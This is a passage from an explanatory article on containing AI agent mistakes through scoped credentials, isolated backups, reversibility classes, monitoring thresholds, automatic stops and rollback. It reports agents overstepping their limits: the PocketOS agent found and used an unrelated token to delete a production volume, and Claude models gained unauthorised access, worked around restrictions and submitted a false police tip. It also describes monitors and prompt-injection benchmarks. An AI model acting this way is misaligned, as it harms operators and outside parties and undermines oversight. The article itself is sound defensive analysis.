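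This is a good argument against relying on scopes alone, but it also applies to brokers, because a capable agent can combine the calls a broker permits in ways nobody planned. The best reason to use both measures is that they fail differently. If an attacker gets around the broker with a stolen key, a narrow scope limits what that key can do. If a service offers only broad scopes, a broker that reads requests can add the missing restrictions. Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also call for human approval of the most dangerous actions.

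### A worked example with Railway's tokens

Suppose a company runs a project on Railway with two environments, staging and production, and wants an agent to fix a problem in staging. The company could give the agent an account token, like the one at PocketOS, or a project token, which works in a single environment of one project, according to Railway's *Public API*.

| Call | Account token | Project token for staging |
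|---|---|---|
| Read the owner's name and email address | Succeeds | Fails |
| Deploy new code to staging | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Look up one staging service directly | Succeeds | May fail |
| Delete a volume that only staging uses | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Delete a volume that only production uses | Succeeds | Should fail |
| Delete or restore a production backup | Succeeds | Should fail |

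Railway documents the first two rows for both tokens. The cautious entries for the project token are inferences, because the documentation does not list which tokens can delete a volume. In *API key with restricted scope*, an older thread on Railway's forum, pascal reported that a project token could look up its project but not an individual service inside it, so project tokens may be weaker than their description suggests. The Daily WTF, however, found that the narrowest token could do anything in its environment.

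Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, and the deletion command applies to the volume. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, the project token would protect production only if Railway checked the token against every environment that the deletion affected. The company should test this on a disposable project before relying on the token.

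The company should also check how its software handles refused requests. When Railway denies a request, it still returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and puts "Not Authorized" in a list of errors. A program that checks only the status would record a refused deletion as complete. The agent might then continue as if the volume were gone.

Railway's OAuth access is another way to limit what the agent can do. The user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and according to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, the resulting token cannot grant more than the user's own role allows. A company could therefore create a separate user with few rights and connect the agent through that account.

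### Putting backups in other hands

Railway's interface for volumes also creates, restores and deletes their backups. An account token therefore lets its holder manage volumes, delete their backups and restore them. Other platforms have finer-grained permissions. Northflank's *Delete volume backup* lists a dedicated permission for deleting a backup, so an operator can withhold it from an agent that manages volumes. Withholding it helps only if the backups survive when the volume is deleted, and the ones PocketOS could see did not.

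A separate backup account with its own administrators and passwords is a stronger barrier. The production system can add copies there, but even an account-wide production token does not grant permission to change or delete them. The separation is weaker if one person's login administers both accounts, or if production controls the encryption key for the copies, because destroying that key makes every copy unreadable.

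Write-once storage, which prevents a copy from being altered or deleted until a set date, also guards against a careless or compromised administrator. Amazon S3 calls this feature Object Lock. In compliance mode, not even the account's most powerful user can delete a locked copy early, while governance mode lets users with a special permission override the lock. The drawback is that the operator must also keep, and pay for, copies made by mistake.

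Delayed deletion still lets an agent delete data but gives people time to stop it. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that Railway was extending the use of its 48-hour window, and according to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. But two days is short. If an agent deleted a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody looked until Monday, the window would have closed. The delay also offers no protection if the agent's credential can shorten or skip it.

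Backups also expire on a schedule. Railway's *Backups* says the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. Users can lock a backup to keep it from expiring, which is worth doing as soon as anyone suspects a problem.

Permission to restore backups needs its own protection. Alchemy's *VolumeBackup*, the documentation of a tool for managing Railway, warns that restoring a backup is destructive to the existing volume. An agent with this permission could therefore erase everything written since the last backup without using a delete command. It is safer to restore into a new database, check the result and then switch the application over. This also preserves the damaged original, which may contain recent records that the backup lacks.

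A small company could divide the work among four identities:

- The agent can read and change the data its task requires. It has no access to backups.
- A backup program can read production data and add copies to the backup account.
- A restoring identity can read the copies and create a new database from them. Only a person can use it, with a login that no machine running an agent stores.
- A retention administrator can change how long copies last. This person seldom logs in, and a second person has to approve any reduction.

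PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had to wait for their providers' staff to restore the surviving copies. Both outages could have been shorter if each had set up its own identity for restoring data and tested it in advance.

None of this helps if the agent had already corrupted the records when the backup program copied them.

### How long access lasts

If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired an hour after it was created, it would probably have been useless. Short lifetimes work well against forgotten credentials, but they hardly help against a mistake that takes only seconds.

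Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority just in time, when a particular action requires it. Because a program needs some credential to request another, they suggest giving it a basic identity that proves only which program it is. A separate service then checks the user, the policy and the proposed call before granting permission to act. They also advise operators to review an agent's access when its tools change. An agent approved to read a calendar becomes far more dangerous if it later gains a payment tool, even if its code is unchanged.

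When something goes wrong, the operator has to revoke access quickly. A Railway API token does not expire within an hour, as an OAuth token does, but it stops working as soon as someone deletes it. Revoking an application's OAuth access prevents it from obtaining new tokens, but a token it already holds can keep working for up to an hour, so the operator should also shut down the agent. A person has to revoke OAuth access in the dashboard because Railway does not offer the standard web address through which a program can revoke tokens.

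A broker makes this easier if every call goes through it. CapSeal can cancel a handle immediately, so the agent's next request fails while other programs continue to use the same underlying key. Without a broker, an operator who has given the same token to an agent and several other programs must interrupt them all to cut off the agent. If the key itself may have leaked, the operator still has to replace it, because the broker cannot control a copy used elsewhere.

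Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including a finished task, unusual calls and signs of a poisoned memory. They recommend suspending or retiring an agent's identity instead of erasing it, so that investigators can still trace what the agent did.

Government guidance on the subject is at an early stage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and other cyber agencies, 2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project to adapt identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a November talk.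 On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still describes the project as soliciting comments.

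## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An agent with carefully separated credentials can still send the wrong email, so its operator has to decide which of the permitted actions it may take alone. The permission doesn't settle this, because one permission can cover both actions that can be undone and actions that can't. For example, a support agent with access to a company's mail account can save a draft, move a message to the trash or send the customer list to a stranger. The mail server checks the same credential for all three, but nobody can take back the customer list once it is sent. Whether someone can repair a mistake depends on facts outside the request, such as who kept the old data and who has read the message since.

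How easily an action can be undone also differs from how much harm it does. A typo in a public post can be seen by thousands of people before it is corrected, and that can't be undone, but it hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi note the opposite case, in which an action does serious harm before anyone compensates for it. They therefore use reversibility alongside permissions and severity ratings.

### Five classes

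Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, sort tool calls into five levels. Several of the examples below come from Git, where a "commit" saves a version of a project and "staging" selects the changes for the next commit.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Show the staged changes |
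| R1, restorable | The principal can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | Make a commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Repair needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Unstage changes |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Run a command that changes database records |

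The principal is the person or program whose existing authority and recovery tools count in the assessment. Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave a small trace in the database's internal records. Unstaging a file is R3 because the user may have edited it after staging it, in which case staging it again would select the newer version. The database command is R4 because the tool makes its changes permanent before it returns, so a later rollback request cannot undo them.

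R1 is the hardest class to justify because exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who saw or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion did not qualify, even though the data came back. Railway had a copy, but Crane could not restore it himself, so for him the deletion was R3. Zhai and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in April 2026 with reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, but it has no separate class for data that only someone else can restore.

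### One tool, several classes

A tool's name often gives too little information to classify a call, so Waghmare and Sufi's classifier also reads the call's arguments. It starts with a base class that reflects the broadest thing the tool can do, then applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. For example, a rule can lower a file edit to R0 if the arguments specify only a preview. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the call keeps its base class. A tool the classifier does not recognise gets R4.

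A rule that lowers an action's class should match only a narrow form of call known to be safe. Checking that a call contains no dangerous words is not enough, because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the environment. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers, while a form that saved every change locally lost nothing. They rate closing a tab R3, which looks too strict for the form that saved its text and may be too lenient for the rich-text editor.

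An operator can also lower a call's class by preparing a way to undo it. If software saves a private file before the agent edits it, the edit can count as R1. The operator must declare what the software saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts, and the software must confirm the copy before the edit goes ahead. If the save fails, the original class applies again. *irredux*, a small open-source tool for coding agents, uses the same idea for shell commands. It takes a snapshot of the project's files before the agent acts and asks the user only about actions that a snapshot couldn't reverse. The agent can then delete a build folder without a prompt, but uploading the same folder to a public website should require one.

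### Soft delete and disclosure

Permanently deleting a folder is R4 if no other copy exists. Soft delete can make the same request R1, because the user can restore the folder until the undo window closes. This assumes that the folder was private, so no outsider has reacted to its absence, and that the agent cannot also empty the trash.

A live production database is a harder case, even with an undo window like Railway's. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to a service's availability in R3. Customers notice an outage even if the owner later restores every row.

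Disclosure stays at R4 no matter what copies the operator keeps, because it changes what other people know. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate a message intended for outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, and they do not let operators override that rating.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a company that sends an offer, then withdraws it after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal works, but the supplier's action stands because the company's software did not perform it and cannot compensate for it. The company's only remaining control is to decide who sees the offer, and when, before sending it. Email programs with an "undo send" button wait a few seconds before sending, so the button can stop a message before anyone receives it. Some agent runtimes hold back outward actions for the same reason.

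The rule is arguably too strict for secrets that an operator can replace, such as an API key, which is useless once its owner revokes it. But to treat the leak as undone, the owner would have to know that nobody used the key before then. Other secrets, such as medical records, can't be replaced.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Most of the tools, 333, change nothing (R0). Of the 203 that change something, 31 were rated R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115, or 57%, irreversible (R4). That percentage probably overstates the danger of typical calls, since each rating reflects the broadest thing a tool can do.

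The ratings are also drafts that the two researchers wrote with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, because Sufi made 139 of the new ratings by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches.

The disagreement was worst for R1, the only class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 draft R1 ratings. This is partly because the boundary of the class is unclear. For example, changing a shared file may send colleagues an automatic alert. Such incidental notifications do not count under the written rules, but a reviewer who treats them as outside observation will choose a higher class. The low match rate does not show which set of ratings is better, but it does mean that an operator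 should check any R1 rating before relying on it.

The classifier passed all 738 checks of its argument rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks confirm only that the classifier follows them.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Since March 2025, the protocol has let a server's developers label each tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it can reach an open-ended set of outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, says that a tool without hints is assumed to be potentially destructive and able to reach such systems. It also tells client programs not to trust hints from untrusted servers, because a server could label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files.

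Even accurate hints leave out most of the information recovery requires. Trofimov and Novikov found no hint for whether an action can be compensated, whether a program can hold it back, or who will be able to see it. Waghmare and Sufi found the same gap when they translated the hints into their classes. They assigned read-only tools to R0, other open-world tools to R4, and other closed-world tools to R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints could produce R2.

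They could compare the translated hints with the draft ratings for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints stricter for 85 and looser for 33. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. If an operator required approval for tools at R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the draft ratings would remove the approval requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41. Nobody has established which label is right in these cases.

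Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools across 195 servers, and every server labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none, but one publisher had fully labelled 44,227 of the 98,291. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no labels. The destructive hint gave usable information for 12.9% of all the tools and marked 3.1% as destructive.

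Most programs that run agents would not act on the hint anyway. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and development kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Some of the 39 ask the user before ordinary tool calls whether or not the tool is marked, and the others run the call without asking. The protocol's maintainers counted five open proposals for new labels or related features in March 2026, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) for the July revision lists no change to the hints.

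### Replaying recorded runs

Sorting actions into classes is worth the effort only if it catches mistakes that a simpler rule would miss. Waghmare and Sufi looked for such cases in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the agent read material in which the benchmark had planted an attacker's instructions, and the other 1,209 were benign. The researchers counted the calls at which different policies would have stopped to ask for approval.

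The simpler policy requires approval for calls that write data. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" requires approval for calls rated R2 or above, and a call's rating can depend on what the agent did earlier. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out is rated R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

Attacks reached their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The session guard would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, while the simpler policy would have stopped 18. In the benign runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler policy 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each.

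All 11 extra catches depend on how Waghmare and Sufi classified web visits. Opening a page sends a request to an outside server, and a manipulated agent can put stolen data in the address. When they counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 actions, no more than the simpler policy. The replay is therefore a good reason to treat web requests as possible leaks, but it offers no evidence that the five classes add anything beyond that. An operator could add the same rule to the simpler policy without rating any tools.

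The recordings also cannot show what would have happened after a pause. A hurried person might have approved the attack, or the agent might have tried another route.

### POLAR: searching for a way back

The Reversibility Classes rely on a rating that someone wrote in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a paper from October, describe a program that looks for a recovery path each time an agent proposes a change:

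1. It rebuilds a description of the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls.
2. It searches a hand-written list of relations between tools for calls that would undo the proposed one. If the agent proposes several calls, the search starts from the last and works backwards.
3. It gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1.
4. It refuses the proposal if it finds no complete path, or if the weakest step scores below 0.80.

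The score depends on the kind of undo. Each relation has a weight w that reflects its author's confidence in it. An exact inverse scores w. An undo that works only under some condition scores w if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − l), where l is a preset weight for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or affects an outside party scores 0.

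Suppose the author is 0.95 confident that cancelling a booking compensates for making it. With a loss weight of 0.10, the step scores 0.855 and passes, but with a weight of 0.20, it scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking. The weakest step sets the score for the whole path, so several steps that are easy to undo cannot make up for one that is impossible to undo.

POLAR does not carry out or fully simulate the recovery, so a path it finds may still fail. Like the registry, it also depends on judgements people make in advance. If whoever writes the list forgets that a tool sends an email, POLAR may approve a call that nobody can undo.

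Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs per model at each company. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in 8 of the 18 model and company pairs. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models scored lower, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.46 to 0.21.

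The search for a recovery path may contribute little to the airline gains. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so POLAR refused almost every change when Kang and colleagues restricted it to exact inverses. The reward for one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose by 0.087 under this restriction and by 0.080 with the full method. Weaker models may make more bad changes, so blocking most changes would help them. Reward is also a poor measure of safety here, because nobody labelled which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have caused harm.

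The retail results suggest that refusing every action that cannot be undone may block what the customer wants. POLAR stopped gpt-oss-120B from processing returns of delivered goods 150 times. Under Waghmare and Sufi's R4, a person can still authorise such an action. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that asks the customer for consent, but their surviving records are too incomplete to compare it with the version that refuses.

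## Detecting a bad action while it can still be undone

Even an action that an operator has correctly rated as restorable stays that way only for a while. A soft-deleted folder, for example, eventually leaves the trash. The operator can take the action back only if

time to detect + time to stop < undo window.

The time to detect runs from when the action takes effect until a person or program identifies it as wrong. The time to stop is how long it then takes someone to read the alert, halt the agent and tell the service to reverse the action.

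At PocketOS, a longer undo window would have helped far more than quicker detection. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface treated it as final. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but he could not have cancelled the deletion even if he had noticed it after ten seconds. Railway now delays the same request by 48 hours, which would have left him at least 47 hours and 50 minutes to cancel it.

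Some actions cannot be given an undo window, so a monitor has to judge the request before the tool call runs. Where a window exists, the monitor can wait for better evidence, such as the state of the database after the action.

### Signs that something is wrong

A sudden rise in deletions is the simplest sign to look for. A program counts the deletions each agent makes per minute and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit. This works against an agent that removes customers one by one. It would have missed the PocketOS deletion because a single request did all the damage, so counting the rows or bytes destroyed is better if the service reports them.

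A call can be suspicious because of the credential it uses, even when the amount of activity is normal. A monitor with a list of the commands usually sent with each token could have flagged the PocketOS deletion, which used a token the company had created for managing web domains. To build such a list, the service or a credential broker has to log which credential each call used.

An invariant is a condition that should hold in the data whatever the agent is doing. For example, every order should belong to an existing customer, and the number of customers should not fall by more than 1% in an hour. A broken invariant is strong evidence of damage, but only appears after the damage has happened. Checking invariants also won't catch errors that leave the records consistent, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

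Decoy credentials are realistic-looking keys that grant no access. An operator leaves one in a file that no legitimate task needs, and the service raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. False alarms should be rare, though they are slightly more likely with agents, because an agent stuck on a legitimate task may search for keys and try any it finds. An alarm would still be useful in that case, since the PocketOS deletion began with such a search. Decoys don't detect an agent that misuses its own key.

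A monitor can also compare the action with the task. Some of the methods surveyed in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) assess each proposed tool call alongside the user's request and the session history. But agents also take benign actions outside the scope of the task, at rates of up to 17.1% in a measurement cited by Rashidi (2026) in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. If a monitor raised an alarm at every departure from the task, many of the alarms would probably be about harmless actions, such as tidying up a file.

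### Setting a threshold

Most of these signs are a matter of degree, so a monitor needs a baseline of normal behaviour and a threshold at which it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent deletes an average of 20 records a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 5. If the daily counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of 35 would produce a false alarm about once every 740 days. A company running 1,000 such agents would get one or two false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch smaller accidents but increase the false alarms to about 23 a day.

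Agents' behaviour is usually less regular than this. An agent might correctly delete 3,000 records on the day a large customer closes its account. It might edit a file in one run and, given the same job again, delete the file and write a new one. If the operator changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the old baseline is also out of date.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much worse attack detectors do on unfamiliar tasks, using recorded sessions of agents calling tools, many of which an attacker had manipulated. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. One detector used only metadata, such as the name of each tool and the length of its response. It scored 0.898 when the test sessions came from the same tasks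 as the training sessions, but only 0.640 on new tasks, because much of its performance on familiar tasks depended on which tools each task used.

Detectors that used the text of the tools' inputs and responses did better, with a comparable model scoring 0.891 on new tasks. This makes sense because deleting the right file and deleting the wrong one look the same without the file name. However, the monitoring system then has to process any customer data that passes through the agent's tools.

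A fixed limit, such as "no more than 100 deletions without approval", is crude, but it doesn't depend on past behaviour, so it still works after the operator changes the model.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the results look like this:

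| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | about 998,990 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is below 1%. Its recall is the share of harmful actions it catches. Precision is low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Perfect recall would barely raise precision, adding only half a real alarm a day. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

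False alarms also use up the time available to undo a bad action. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, one reviewer can check 240 in an eight-hour day. About 770 would be left over after the first day, so a new alarm at the back of the queue would wait more than three days. A 48-hour undo window would close before anyone checked it, even if the detector had flagged the bad action immediately.

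A second check can make the queue manageable. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, people receive about nine real alarms and ten false ones a day. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which may not be true if both are AI models reading the same log.

OpenAI monitors its internal agents in layers so that responders can intervene before an incident escalates. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response.

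Serious incidents can be much rarer than ten in a million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

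Milder misbehaviour is more common. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, says the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 100 outputs per million and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than two per million. These figures exclude anything the monitoring missed.

### Tests on agents' logs

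Researchers have mostly tested detectors on data in which bad behaviour is far more common than this. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents a detector that learns templates of an agent's normal behaviour and checks new runs against them. Zavrak reports that it achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) above 0.94. The detector's developers built the benchmark used to test it, and the method needs labelled templates for each kind of task.

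Zavrak's own best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.975 on new tasks. But the main dataset contained 3,797 attacked sessions and only 605 benign ones, so precision measured on it would poorly predict precision at a company where one action in 100,000 is harmful. The benign sessions also came from eight AI models, while the attacks all targeted a single model, so part of a detector's score could have come from recognising that model's typical behaviour.

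These detectors classify a session only after it has ended. If an agent makes a mistake at the start of a three-hour session, detection is delayed by three hours. That delay is acceptable when the action can be undone for 48 hours, but it is too long for recalling an email. Neither *TraceAegis* nor Zavrak's study provides evidence from a live service, where an alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it.

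Other results vary widely. Among the earlier detectors that Zavrak reviews, one achieved up to 98% detection using 16 measurements of each run. Another, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

A small test cannot establish a low false alarm rate. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared detectors on 51 anomalous and 24 normal scenarios from computer security logs, which did not come from agents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, caught 45 of the anomalies and raised two false alarms, a precision of 96%. OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, a conventional detector, caught 13 and raised no false alarms. However, a detector with a 10% false alarm rate would still have about an 8% chance of raising none in 24 normal cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

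### Stopping an agent automatically

If an action has a short undo window, software may have to respond before a person can. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six responses besides allowing or denying a request. The system can pause the agent, escalate the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an action already taken. Tallam's prototype makes decisions in a few microseconds, but nobody has yet tested the full design on a live agent benchmark.

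An operator can also limit the agent's calls per minute or revoke its credentials. A rate limit lets legitimate work continue but does little against a single destructive call. If the alarm was false, an email deferred for an hour is sent an hour late. An agent restricted to read access can keep investigating a problem without changing anything. Revoking credentials is the most thorough of these measures and can be the most disruptive.

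Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each old record once it has copied it. After 6,000 records, the system responds to a false alarm by revoking the agent's credentials. Neither database is complete, and a billing program that reads only one of them will miss thousands of customers. A pause would leave the same split, but the agent could finish the job once someone dismissed the alarm. If the agent had copied every record before deleting any, the operator could have stopped it safely at any point during the copying.

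Whether to stop an agent depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be that probability, H the harm that a correct stop would prevent, and C the cost of a wrong stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. With 9.5 real alarms for every 1,000 false ones, H has to be more than about 105 times C. If a wrong stop wastes $20 of work, a correct one has to prevent more than about $2,100 of harm.

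Deleting a production database easily passes that test, but drafting a bad email does not. A long undo window lowers H, because an operator who waits for better evidence can still restore the data. Alarms from decoy credentials have a much higher p, so they can justify immediate revocation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop already in use. A classifier checks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its testing environment, or that unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task probably does little harm here because the company can repeat the test, but it would do more harm if a customer were halfway through a payment.

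Operators can also stop a whole deployment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, which can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step.

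### When outsiders bear the delay

Slow detection can leave other people to deal with an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a flaw in server software, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

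On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the site gave no description. According to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that only compared the action with those rules might have allowed it.

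Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October that its model had sent a false homicide tip through a website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The model had sent the tip 81 days earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of it until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

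Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, however, the spam marking kept the tip from investigators, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part. If a detective had received the tip, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead before the company warned them. Anthropic could not withdraw the form, but a prompt warning would have let the police discard it before anyone acted on it.

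The way Anthropic searched its records probably contributed to the delay. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, most of the cases surfaced in a review that began in July. The company started with cybersecurity tests, then widened the review to other tests with possible internet access, and looked for severe incidents before milder ones. This order was reasonable, but it meant that the company didn't get to a false murder tip until late. The report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

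Gaps in a search can delay detection even longer. One of the four more serious incidents Anthropic described in September happened in January. The company found it only after discovering in August that its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and the result does not show how often the tools would block harmless actions.

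Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The PocketOS agent did something similar. It is therefore promising to monitor for refused requests followed by attempts to reach the same resource another way, although this would also flag some legitimate retries.

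## Rolling back with snapshots, transactions and compensating actions

Stopping an agent does not undo its damage. The operator can then restore the old data or take compensating actions. Some newer systems also hold back the agent's emails and other outward actions until the whole task has succeeded, in case it fails.

### What snapshots and checkpoints miss

A snapshot can only restore what it recorded. Rewinding Claude Code, for instance, does not undo changes made through shell commands, and no checkpoint of an agent's session can restore a database on another company's servers.

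Developers often use Git to undo an agent's changes to a project, but it also has gaps. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, tested several ways to undo five scripted failures. After each of 15 trials, they counted the remaining file differences and checked whether the interrupted work could continue.

| Method | Differences left (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|
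| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands put back the files Git was tracking but left behind new ones the agent had created. Adding the clean command removed most of these, but the repair still failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git does not fully record. Cleaning can also delete a person's unfinished work, because it removes untracked files no matter who created them.

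The researchers who built the Cordon prototype also wrote the failures used to test it, so its perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of damage. To save time, Cordon omits several large folders from the copies it makes for shell commands, including the folder where Git stores a project's history. An operator would need another way to protect that history.

### Why backups need restore tests

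In the three trials that failed after cleaning, the project could look right and still not work. The same can happen with a backup. A backup program's "completed" message shows that it copied something, but a restore works only if the copy is complete, it is readable, someone has the decryption key, the login used for the restore works, and the current version of the application accepts the old data. If each of these five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 77% of the time.

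An untested backup is weak evidence that an operator can recover. Grigorev, who lost the DataTalks.Club database, admitted that he had never tested a full restore. TV4 blamed a failed backup for the loss of its edited series.

A useful restore test follows the steps people would take in an emergency. Staff should first disconnect a separate test environment from outside services, or the restored billing program might send customers real invoices. They then use the emergency login to restore the latest copy into that environment and look for the newest record, which gives the recovery point. Next, they start the application, perform an ordinary task such as placing an order, and note how long the whole process took, which gives the recovery time. A successful test goes out of date because a later change to the database could break the restore.

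### Sagas: undoing a long task step by step

Databases have long used transactions to avoid half-finished work. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either makes permanent together (commits) or abandons together (aborts). The database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, to keep other programs from interfering.

Locks work well for a transaction that takes milliseconds but badly for one that takes hours. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) points out that a long transaction delays shorter ones that need the same records. A long transaction is also more likely to end in a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for the other to release a lock. The paper cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling the number makes deadlocks 16 times as common.

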